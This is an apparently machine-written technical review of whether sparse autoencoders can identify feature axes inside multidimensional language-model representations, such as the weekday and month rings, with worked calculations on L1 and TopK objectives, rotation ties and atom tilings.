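# Identifiability of feature bases inside multidimensional concept representations

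## Features that need more than one direction, and what it means to identify them

For each token of a text (a word or a fragment of one), every layer of a language model produces an activation vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work inside, treat this vector as a sum of parts. Each part represents one feature, a concept or property such as "this word is a weekday". A feature basis is the set of directions along which one measures those parts.

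A choice of feature directions is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the features or flipping a sign. If a feature occupies one direction, the task is to find that direction. Other features occupy a plane, a larger subspace or a curved region. For these, the activations may determine the region but not which axes, if any, belong inside it.

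### Directions, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Most work in the field starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) split it into the claim that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that an activation vector is a sparse sum of features, with only a few of the many possible ones contributing at a time. They propose keeping the second claim and dropping the first. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) find that earlier work did not consistently treat the hypothesis as falsifiable. They argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the definition of a feature and the evaluation data.

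A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, provided few are active together. This is called superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear readout recovers a feature to within a small error, from non-linear superposition, where recovery requires a non-linear decoder.

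The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. Its units are called latents. Each latent has an activation value, which changes with the input, and a fixed unit-length decoder direction, called its atom. The atoms together form the dictionary. The list of latent activations for one input is that input's code, and the latents with non-zero values are its support. The SAE rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the atoms, each weighted by its entry in the code. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) used a dictionary of 24,576 atoms for GPT-2's 768-dimensional vectors and aimed for 120 active latents per token.

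In the version with an L1 penalty, training looks for an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, whose columns $d_j$ are the atoms, that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big( \tfrac12 \lVert h_i - D\,a(h_i)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(h_i)\rVert_1 \Big), \qquad \lVert d_j\rVert_2 = 1,$$

where $h_i$ is an activation vector and $a(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(E^\top h)$ is its code, leaving out bias terms. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of the latent activations and charges $\lambda$ per unit, which pushes most of them to zero. The unit-length rule closes a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink the code and lengthen the atoms to match, and pay almost nothing.

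TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call this the most popular choice at present. An L1 penalty depends on the total activation, however many latents share it, whereas TopK limits the number of active latents but not their total activation. Two dictionaries can therefore score equally under one rule and unequally under the other. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage. For an input of length $t$ lying exactly along one atom, the best L1 code is $t-\lambda$, which is slightly too small, while the best TopK code is $t$.

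### The ring of weekdays

The best-known exception to the rule of one direction per feature was found using SAEs. Engels and colleagues reasoned that an SAE would represent a feature filling a plane with many atoms that lie in that plane. They grouped atoms by the angles between them, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result along its principal components, the axes of greatest variance. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one group placed the seven weekdays in calendar order around a circle. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, the days and months also formed circles. The circle usually appears on the second and third components. The first tracks intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

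Two terms help here. The feature subspace is the lowest-dimensional linear space that contains everything one concept contributes to the activations, and the feature manifold is the curved set on which the concept's values lie. For an ideal weekday ring the subspace is a plane and the manifold is a one-dimensional curve in it. The sparse-sum picture then becomes

$$h = \sum_i V_i z_i + \xi ,$$

in which the columns of $V_i$ span the subspace of feature $i$, $z_i$ holds the feature's coordinates there, $\xi$ is noise, and only a few $z_i$ differ from zero. Turning the columns of $V_i$ and turning $z_i$ back by the same amount leaves $h$ unchanged, so the formula names subspaces but no axes.

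A cloud of points that fills a plane does not yet prove a two-dimensional feature, because two unrelated one-dimensional features fill a plane as well. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions:

- the parts are independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$;
- the distribution is a mixture of non-overlapping pieces, one of them of lower dimension.

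The latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, while dog breeds might form a mixture, since a text usually mentions one breed at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift separates it into independent parts or a mixture. An evenly filled ring is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and no straight line contains more than a vanishing share of the ring's points.

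Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so two indices measure how closely a feature meets them. The separability index is the minimum mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, in bits; a low value means the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band around some line; a high value means the feature is nearly a mixture. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 0.475. An irreducible synthetic shape scored 2.68 bits and 0.18, and a reducible one scored 0.37 bits and 0.64, so the weekdays fall between the two. The three circular clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000, which makes them good candidates, though they don't clearly pass the test.

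The test is also purely statistical, and a network may not use a plane as a unit even if the data fill it. Engels and colleagues checked separately whether networks do, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then located the circle at the weekday's token, moved the activation to another day's place on it, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as swapping the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

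*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines calendar sums in the related model Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, this model adds 6 and 8 using the same 28 neurons in layer 18 that it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February. Probes found the circle at the token that names the month or day, but not at the final token, where the addition happens, until layers 22 to 25. So the circle seems to represent the month or day the question mentions, and Engels and colleagues' stronger claim, that it is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, does not carry over to this model.

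The other experiment concerns the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very early" and "very late" push a weekday towards its neighbours, as though the ring represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the push but found it small. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times rotated a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", rotated it about as much as clock times did. When they moved an activation steadily around the ring at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. In natural text, the activations formed seven clusters after they subtracted the shift that the surrounding words impose on all seven days alike. They interpret the ring as seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They also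 note that the weekday concept has only seven values, so it is a poor guide to concepts like colour.

This matters for the irreducibility test. If the weekdays were exactly the seven corners of a heptagon, they would count as a mixture on a literal reading of the definition, because a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the points. They would still need a plane, since seven points on a circle do not fit on a line, but the idea that they form one smooth, indivisible object would be weaker.

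### Pieces of different dimension

A feature's dimension may also vary from place to place. A stratified space consists of smooth pieces, or strata, each with its own fixed dimension, like a sheet of paper with a thread glued to it at one end. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for strata in the last-layer vectors of several language models. They took 500 texts from each of six sources, sorted the vectors into five groups, and counted how many principal components cover 75% of the variance in each group. The counts ran from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa, from 2 to 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 3 to 12 in a small distilled DeepSeek model. This is weak evidence for strata, because they fixed the number of groups at five in advance, and almost any partition of unevenly distributed vectors gives groups with unequal counts, whether or not strata exist.

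Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface. On a smooth surface of dimension $n$, the number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^n$, so a plot of log-count against log-distance is a straight line with slope $n$. A significant kink in that line counts against a smooth surface at that point. They found such kinks at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. The smallest p-values in each model are below one in a million after accounting for multiple testing, so chance does not explain all of these kinks.

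Still, that is about one token in a thousand. A kink can also come from a smooth surface that bends sharply, and as Robinson and colleagues say, rejecting smoothness does not show which structure holds instead. The estimated dimension depends heavily on the measuring distance, with GPT-2's median at 389 at short range and 14 at long range. And the test covers only input embeddings, the fixed table of vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) describes one model's token space as a union of strata of dimension 14 or less, but *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) states that no method yet characterises the strata of a noisy sample precisely. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025)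 infers strata only indirectly, from SAE codes under added noise. It seems fairly safe to say that local dimension varies across input embeddings, but clean strata remain a conjecture for the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

The literature uses "identifiable" in two senses, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Statistical identifiability means that independent trainings of the same model yield the same representation. Structural identifiability means that every training yields the representation that corresponds to the hidden factors behind the data. Both hold only up to an error $\epsilon$ and a set of harmless transformations.

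Whether two SAEs agree on a multidimensional feature can depend on which transformations count as harmless. Suppose both use a pair of atoms to represent the weekday plane, but one pair is rotated relative to the other. The SAEs agree if rotations count as harmless, but disagree if only reordering and sign changes do, even though they have found the same plane. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello adopt the stricter standard for SAEs, under which two training runs agree when a single reordering, with sign changes, approximately aligns both the dictionaries and the codes.

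If two runs both recover the true code, they must agree with each other. Let $u$ be the true code, and let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders from two runs. Suppose $Pf$ and $P'f'$ each lie within $\epsilon$ of $u$, where $P$ and $P'$ reorder the features and change their signs. Then $Pf$ and $P'f'$ lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other. Undoing $P$ changes no lengths, so $f$ and $P^{-1}P'f'$ also lie within $2\epsilon$, and the runs agree to that precision up to order and sign. So if two runs differ by more than $2\epsilon$ under every reordering and choice of signs, at least one of them misses the truth by more than $\epsilon$. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello settle for agreement because the true concepts of a language model are not available for comparison, while an SAE can be trained twice.

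SAE training runs can all agree on a dictionary without recovering the true features. For example, suppose the seven weekdays are exact points, equally spaced on a circle of radius one around the origin, and an SAE with seven latents is trained on them with an L1 penalty. The best dictionary has one atom pointing at each day. Each input then needs only one latent, and no other set of seven atoms does as well, so every successful run returns the same dictionary. That dictionary is correct if the data came from seven separate concepts, but if the data came from one cyclic variable with two coordinates, every run has replaced that variable with seven latents that look unrelated. The agreement between runs is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

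### Ties and preferred distortions

An SAE can miss the intended decomposition for two reasons. One is a tie, in which several decompositions have equal reconstruction error and equal sparsity penalty, so the objective does not distinguish between them. The other is a preferred distortion, in which an unintended decomposition scores strictly better on the objective than the intended one.

Points spread evenly around a circle of radius one show both. Suppose the intended description is one feature with two perpendicular axes. Latent activations cannot be negative, so each axis needs an atom at either end, which makes four atoms 90 degrees apart. A point midway between two atoms needs an activation of 0.71 on each, for an L1 norm of 1.41, while a point on an atom has an L1 norm of 1. With evenly spaced atoms an angle $\delta$ apart (in radians), the average L1 norm for exact reconstruction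 is $(2/\delta)\tan(\delta/2)$. The table compares three dictionaries on this average and on the mean squared error of the best TopK codes.

| Dictionary | L1 cost, exact reconstruction | TopK error, k = 2 | TopK error, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four atoms, 90° apart | 1.273 | 0 | 0.182 |
| The same four atoms, all turned by 45° | 1.273 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Eight atoms, 45° apart | 1.055 | 0 | 0.050 |

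The two four-atom dictionaries tie in every column, and rotating by any other angle would give the same numbers. Under the L1 penalty, the eight-atom dictionary is a preferred distortion because it lowers the loss by 17%, even though four atoms already reconstruct every point perfectly. With TopK and $k=2$, all three dictionaries tie. With $k=1$, the eight-atom dictionary is better again, this time because it has lower error. So whether a dictionary is a distortion or a tie depends on the objective. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general form of the L1 result. If a feature is spread evenly over a sphere in two or more dimensions and the penalty is not too large, adding any new direction within the subspace to a perpendicular basis strictly lowers the loss under the best codes. They do not extend the claim to TopK.

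The two failures need different remedies. More data cannot break a tie, because the tied dictionaries score the same on all of it, so choosing between them requires a further fact or assumption. When a distorted dictionary scores better than the intended one, more data and better optimisation make training more likely to land on the distorted one, so the objective or the architecture has to change.

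Both failures occur in actual training. Engels and colleagues trained small L1 SAEs on points from a single circle. With two latents the sparsity penalty was 1.93, partly because two non-negative latents can cover a circle only if the SAE also shifts its origin. With ten latents the atoms spread out around the circle, and the penalty fell to 1.27 and 1.28 with two different random seeds. The lower penalty favors the distortion of using ten atoms instead of two, and the two ten-atom dictionaries are practically tied.

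## Why a subspace has no preferred axes

The two four-atom dictionaries in the table above tied because each is a rotated copy of the other. Such ties can also occur when the points don't form a circle. Every subspace of two or more dimensions has infinitely many sets of perpendicular axes, and each set describes every point in the subspace exactly. A sparsity penalty can rank these sets only to the extent that the points are spread unevenly around the subspace.

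### One point, many sets of coordinates

Take a feature that occupies a $b$-dimensional subspace of activation space. Let $D$ be a matrix with $b$ perpendicular rows of unit length, one for each axis, and let $z$ be the row of a point's $b$ coordinates, so that the point is $zD$. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a $b \times b$ matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Then

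$$zD = z(Q^\top Q)D = (zQ^\top)(QD).$$

The rows of $QD$ are new perpendicular axes for the same subspace, and $zQ^\top$ holds the point's coordinates along them. In a plane, turning the axes by 45 degrees changes a point's coordinates from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.71, -0.71)$, but each set of coordinates, combined with its own axes, gives the same activation. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) conclude that the unit of such a feature is the subspace rather than any particular basis.

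The matrix $Q$ has $b(b-1)/2$ free angles, because giving each row unit length puts $b$ constraints on its $b^2$ entries and making each pair of rows perpendicular adds another $b(b-1)/2$. A plane has one free angle, a three-dimensional subspace has three and a six-dimensional one has 15. The GPT-2 model of Dalili and Mahdavi replaces single atoms with 4,096 groups of six directions, so its reconstructions leave 61,440 angles undetermined. Reorderings and sign changes are also possible, but they are harmless.

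If only reconstruction counts, the axes need not even be perpendicular. For any invertible $b \times b$ matrix $A$, replacing the axes $D$ with $AD$ and the coordinates $z$ with $zA^{-1}$ gives the same reconstruction, because $zD = (zA^{-1})(AD)$. In a plane, for example, any two directions that are not parallel form a basis. The matrix $A$ has $b^2$ free parameters. If every axis must have unit length, $b(b-1)$ remain, twice as many as a rotation has. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) lists order, scale and linear combination as the ambiguities of feature recovery. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) adds that the true dictionary can be identified only under strong structural assumptions, even when the data has no noise.

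A sparsity penalty removes extreme choices of axes, such as nearly parallel ones. If the two axes of a plane are only 10 degrees apart, a unit vector perpendicular to their bisector has coordinates 5.7 and −5.7, for an L1 norm of 11.5. With perpendicular axes, a unit vector's L1 norm is at most 1.41. The penalty therefore pushes the axes apart, but the problem of choosing their rotation remains.

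Principal components, which order axes by variance, can identify axes for an elongated cloud of points but not for a ring. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) studies word embeddings, the fixed vectors that simple language models learn from how often words occur near each other. It proves that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, the coordinates of the months come in sine and cosine pairs of equal amplitude. The two axes of a pair then have equal variance, so any rotation of them is an equally good pair of principal components. Real co-occurrences of months follow this pattern only roughly, so an actual calculation will return definite axes, but small irregularities in the data will determine which ones.

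The choice of axes matters to anyone who reads latents one at a time. Suppose a label takes the values 1 and −1 and sits entirely in the first of two coordinates, while the second coordinate is an unrelated coin flip between 1 and −1. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate mixes the two. A classifier that reads one new coordinate is right 75% of the time, compared with 100% for the old first coordinate. A classifier that reads both new coordinates is still always right. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026) proves the general version for linear autoencoders: rotation doesn't affect the performance of a linear probe on all coordinates, but it can hurt a probe on only a few.

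Gupte and colleagues used the result to interpret an experiment in which they trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on its own output for five generations. Adapting the original SAE to each generation largely restored its reconstruction. Probes that read every latent also recovered, but probes limited to the top few latents did not. A rotation would produce this pattern, but as they say, the pattern doesn't show that a rotation took place. The effect also varied by layer in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

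Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes each value of a multidimensional feature as defining a ray from the origin, along which the feature grows more intense. One can treat any ray as a one-dimensional feature, but there are infinitely many rays and none is privileged. The note leaves open whether some manifolds have an especially natural set of one-dimensional features. A canonical basis is a set of axes singled out by a fact about the data or the network rather than by convention.

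### How far a penalty on coordinates can choose

Reconstruction cannot supply that fact, but an L1 penalty might, because it depends on the coordinates. Consider a plane with two perpendicular signed axes, each of which an SAE would build from two opposite atoms. If a point of unit length lies at angle $\theta$ and the axes have turned by $\varphi$, exact reconstruction costs

$$|\cos(\theta-\varphi)| + |\sin(\theta-\varphi)|.$$

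Suppose the data consist of four points, 90 degrees apart. The mean penalty is 1 when the axes run through the points and 1.414 when the axes are turned by 45 degrees. Among axes that are otherwise tied, the penalty therefore clearly favors the ones a person would draw.

For a uniform circle, by contrast, the mean $L_1$ norm is the same at every angle of the axes. It is exactly $4/\pi$, listed as 1.273 in the earlier table. Any set of unit-length points has this same average over all angles, because each point's $L_1$ norm averages $4/\pi$ as the axes rotate. An arrangement with a mean below $4/\pi$ at some angles must therefore have a mean above it at others.

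Seven equally spaced weekdays are much closer to the circle than to the four points. A quarter turn of the axes changes nothing except their labels, so what matters is each day's position within a quarter turn. The seven days fall at seven different positions there, 12.9 degrees apart. When one day lies on an axis, the mean cost reaches its minimum,

$$\tfrac17 \cot\!\big(\tfrac{45^\circ}{7}\big) \approx 1.268 .$$

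When the axes have turned a further 6.4 degrees, the loss reaches its maximum, $1/(7\sin(45^\circ/7)) \approx 1.276$, which is 0.6% above its minimum. There are seven equal minima, one for each day, so even exact minimisation would not single out one set of axes.

Months do better than weekdays, although there are more of them. Twelve is divisible by four, so when January lies on an axis, April, July and October do too. The table gives the best and worst angles for each arrangement. The next subsection explains the changes to the weekdays in the last three rows.

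| Unit-length points in a plane | Lowest mean L1 cost | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, 90° apart | 1.000 | 1.414 | 41% |
| Uniform circle | 1.273 | 1.273 | 0 |
| Twelve months, equal spacing | 1.244 | 1.288 | 3.5% |
| Seven weekdays, equal spacing | 1.268 | 1.276 | 0.6% |
| Weekdays, weighted by frequency in writing | 1.257 | 1.286 | 2.3% |
| Weekdays, weighted by frequency in speech | 1.246 | 1.299 | 4.2% |
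| Weekdays, one day moved by 7.5° | 1.252 | 1.291 | 3.1% |

Everything above assumes a dictionary with only two axes. With more atoms than dimensions, the L1 cost can fall below every value in the weekday rows. The next section covers that case.

### What a nearly flat objective does in training

The 0.6% difference is small and would be even smaller in practice. That figure assumes exact reconstruction, whereas L1 training shrinks the code and sets coordinates smaller than $\lambda$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the best possible codes, the gap in total loss between the best and worst angles for the seven days falls to about 0.08%.

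Weekday names are also rare. *Is Saturday the loneliest day of the week?* gives counts from two million words of speech and two million of writing, in which the seven names make up about 0.1% of the spoken words and 0.07% of the written ones. A training batch of 4,000 tokens would therefore hold only three or four of them, and would pull the axes towards whichever days it happened to contain. Over a long run these pulls nearly cancel, leaving a net pull far weaker than the noise. The angle at the end of training would then depend mostly on where the atoms started and on the order of the data, both of which change with the random seed.

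Unequal frequencies would make the objective less flat. Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015) found in *Mental Representations of Weekdays* that Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are mentioned less often than the other days in web pages, in a collection of more than five million books and in the British National Corpus. Weighting equally spaced days by the counts for speech widens the penalty's range to 4.2%, and the penalty is lowest with Friday on an axis. With the counts for writing, the range is 2.3% and the penalty is lowest with Sunday on an axis. The penalty therefore selects axes, and with enough data separate runs might agree on them. But the selection reflects how often people mention each day and changes with the corpus, so it would be odd to read such an axis as a component of the concept.

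Unequal spacing has a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees, where equal spacing would give 51. Moving just one day by 7.5 degrees, which makes one gap 44 degrees and another 59, widens the range from 0.6% to 3.1%.

Scatter in the activations makes the choice of angle matter less. In natural text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday scatter around their mean by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are 0.90 of the radius apart. If that scatter were equal in all directions, it would cut the advantage of the best angle from 41% to about 7% for the four-point data, and almost erase it for seven equally spaced days. The scatter falls to 0.23 of the radius after subtracting the shift that all seven days share, which an SAE may assign to other latents. How much a real SAE's objective varies with angle therefore depends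 partly on how well the SAE separates the weekday from its context, and nobody seems to have measured this variation directly.

### What rotation leaves unchanged

The ambiguity is narrower than it may sound. A rotation changes the coordinates of every point but leaves the following alone:

- the subspace itself, and the projection of any activation onto it;
- the length of every point, and the distance and angle between any two;
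- the order of points round a ring, though a reflection reverses its direction;
- the output of the best linear probe that reads all the coordinates.

The Gram matrix, which lists the inner product of every pair of points, determines all lengths, distances and angles. If $Z$ has one row of coordinates per point, the Gram matrix is $ZZ^\top$. Replacing $Z$ with $ZQ^\top$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, leaves it unchanged because $ZQ^\top QZ^\top = ZZ^\top$. In the word-embedding theory of Karkada and colleagues, co-occurrence statistics determine the Gram matrix of the twelve months once the embedding has enough dimensions. These statistics can therefore fix the shape of the ring of months completely without fixing any axes in its plane.

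Studies of these shapes already compare them only up to rotation. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, predicted the positions of the months from co-occurrence counts in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They compared the prediction with the embeddings in two planes, after fitting one orthogonal transformation to each plane. The mean cosine similarity was 0.96. Fitting alone produces some agreement, but far too little to explain the match, since shuffled month labels scored only 0.35. In the main plane, neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart, compared with 30 degrees in a perfect ring. This median is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes.

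Gupta and colleagues recovered the order of the weekdays using only distances, which are the same in any perpendicular axes. They averaged the activations for each weekday and looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven averages. In every ring they fitted, the tour visited the days in calendar order. The separability index of Engels and colleagues is also the same in any perpendicular axes, because it is a minimum over all rotations. Dalili and Mahdavi use an absorption score for whole concept families that depends only on what an entire group contributes, so relabelling the directions inside the group cannot change it.

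Changing to axes that are not perpendicular preserves fewer properties. A circle becomes an ellipse in the new coordinates, so distances and angles computed from the code no longer match those in the activations. The subspace, the order of points around the ring, and the accuracy of a full linear probe stay the same. Recovering the distances requires either using the reconstructed activations or correcting for the distortion with the angles between the atoms.

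### Planted axes in toy models

Toy models allow a direct test because the experimenter chooses the axes. Suppose a small network stores four features in a plane, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. Every input contains one $x$ feature and one $y$ feature. An SAE trains only on the resulting points, with no labels for the axes that generated them.

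The points may still contain a trace of those axes, depending on the strengths of the features. If the signed strength along each axis follows the same bell curve centred on zero, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. The L1 penalty is then the same for every choice of axes, and no other statistic of the points can identify the planted ones. If an SAE returns a rotated pair, the data therefore give no grounds for calling it wrong.

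Now suppose the two strengths in each input are equal, so that all the points lie on the two diagonals. A point with both strengths equal to $s$ has an L1 norm of $2s$ along the planted axes and $1.41s$ along the diagonals, so an L1 penalty selects the diagonals. This choice is reasonable, because two planted diagonal axes with only one feature active at a time could have produced exactly the same points.

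If the strengths vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the points fill a square whose sides run parallel to the planted axes. The mean penalty is 1 along the planted axes and 0.943 along the diagonals, so minimizing it again selects the diagonals instead of the planted axes, by a margin of 6%. But here the data do contain a trace of the planted axes, since the two coordinates are independent along them and dependent along every other perpendicular pair. A method that looked for independence, a condition that a later section examines, could find them. Principal components could not, because the variance is equal in all directions.

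If an input contains a single feature whose strength is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of its coordinates averages 0.5 along the planted axes and 0.707 along the diagonals. Once such inputs make up more than about 22% of the data, the planted axes give a lower average L1 norm over the whole dataset than the diagonals do.

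## How sparsity covers a subspace or curve with many directions

The weekday values in the last table are based on two axes, which a non-negative SAE builds from four atoms. Real dictionaries often have 32,768 or 65,536 atoms for a 4,096-dimensional activation, so training can add a fifth atom in the weekday plane if it lowers the loss, even though four already reconstruct every point.

For seven exact, equally spaced points, adding atoms stops helping once the dictionary has one atom per day, as in the opening section. The weights then have a mean L1 norm of 1, compared with 1.268 for the best choice of two axes. No dictionary does better, because unit-length atoms whose weights add up to less than 1 cannot produce a vector of length 1. If a feature's values fill a ring continuously, another atom can always lower the mean.

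### N atoms around a ring

Suppose $N$ atoms are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, and only one of them may be active at a time. A point on the circle at angle $\theta$ from its nearest atom gets the activation $\cos\theta$, and its reconstruction error is $\sin\theta$. The error is largest halfway between two neighboring atoms, where $\theta = \pi/N$ and the error is $\sin(\pi/N)$.

If two neighbouring atoms may be active, they can reconstruct every point exactly. Write $\delta = 2\pi/N$ for the gap between neighbours, and let a point lie at angle $\theta$ from one of them. The two activations are $\sin(\delta-\theta)/\sin\delta$ and $\sin\theta/\sin\delta$, and their sum is

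$$\frac{\cos(\theta-\delta/2)}{\cos(\delta/2)} .$$

This is 1 at an atom and largest halfway between two adjacent atoms. Its average over the gap is $(N/\pi)\tan(\pi/N)$, the same formula as in the opening section with $\delta$ written out. The last column of the table gives the reduction from the four-atom value as a share of the largest possible reduction, which would bring the value down to 1.

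| Atoms on the ring | Worst error, one active atom | Mean L1 cost, two active atoms | Share of possible L1 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.273 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.055 | 80% |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.006 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.0003 | 99.9% |

On an evenly filled ring, each doubling of $N$ cuts the L1 penalty's excess over 1 to about a quarter, so the penalty keeps falling as $N$ grows, but by less and less. It therefore favors using as many atoms as the dictionary can spare, which makes the fineness of the tiling a preferred distortion. A gap's contribution to the penalty grows faster than its width, so equal gaps minimize the penalty for a given $N$. Rotating all the atoms together doesn't change the penalty, so the position of the tiling is a tie.

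Trained SAEs behave similarly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the atoms spread around the circle and each latent fired on its own arc. Each increase lowered the loss only slightly, but the loss did not level off until dozens of latents covered the circle.

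With two active latents, the TopK objective doesn't even favour a finer or coarser tiling. The opening section's table showed this for four and eight atoms, and it holds for any set of atoms that leaves no gap of 180 degrees or more. Dalili and Mahdavi embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise, and trained TopK SAEs with 256 latents, four of them active per input. The atoms again specialised in local regions. Four active latents are more than enough for a plane, so the tiling of the circle was probably one of many tied outcomes or an effect of the encoder, not something the objective required.

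### Why an extra atom pays under L1

Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that the L1 objective favours extra atoms depends on the shrinkage of L1 codes, which the ring calculation left out. Suppose the feature fills a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary has $d$ perpendicular atoms whose activations can be positive or negative.

The best code for this dictionary subtracts $\lambda$ from the size of every coordinate. Each axis therefore leaves $\lambda$ unreconstructed, and the residual, the part of the input that the reconstruction misses, has length $\lambda\sqrt d$. Now add one atom along the diagonal between the axes. Giving it a small activation $a$ lowers the reconstruction term by about $a\lambda\sqrt d$ and adds $a\lambda$ to the penalty. Since $\sqrt d$ is more than 1, the change pays. For a general new atom with coordinates $c$ along the old axes, the gain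 per unit of activation is $\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$ on the points whose signs match its own, and this exceeds $\lambda$ whenever the atom mixes two or more axes. The average loss then falls by at least

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\lVert c\rVert_1-1\big)^2\,P_c ,$$

where $P_c$ is the share of points that have matching signs and every coordinate larger than $\lambda$. The condition $\lambda < t/\sqrt d$ ensures that there are some.

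The actual gain is much larger than the guaranteed one. For the point halfway between the two axes of a plane, with $t=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the formula guarantees that the loss drops by at least 0.0009. The best code uses only the new atom and lowers the loss from 0.131 to 0.095, a drop about forty times as large. The guarantee is smaller because the proof holds the old activations fixed while it adds the new one.

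They also consider a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, where the extra atoms are exact copies of basis atoms. This dictionary is not a local minimum, even though the copies do no harm. Turning one copy towards the diagonal by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss, so the loss can decrease steadily as the dictionary moves away from the basis.

This result compares the lowest loss each dictionary can reach when every input has its ideal code, but a trained encoder may not find those codes. The result also does not cover TopK, because once a feature has as many active latents as dimensions, its reconstruction error is already zero and an extra atom cannot reduce it.

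### One atom for every ray

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies L1 dictionaries with an unlimited number of atoms. The paper uses the same objective, with non-negative activations, a free code for every input, and a learned shift $b$ that serves as the origin. If two atoms are active for a data point, a single new atom pointing from $b$ to that point gives the same reconstruction with a smaller total activation. Repeating this for every point gives a dictionary with one atom per data point, which is a global optimum.

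Dorrell's argument that every local optimum is global requires up to $n(n+1)/2$ atoms for $n$ data points, or about $4.5\times10^{16}$ for 300 million training tokens. Much narrower dictionaries can reach the same optimum, though, because points on the same ray from $b$ can share an atom, and points within $\lambda$ of $b$ need none. The dictionary therefore needs only as many atoms as it takes rays from $b$ to cover the remaining points. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, $b$ sits at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. When Dorrell trained a 30-atom dictionary on points that formed a cross in the plane, only four atoms ever fired, one for each arm.

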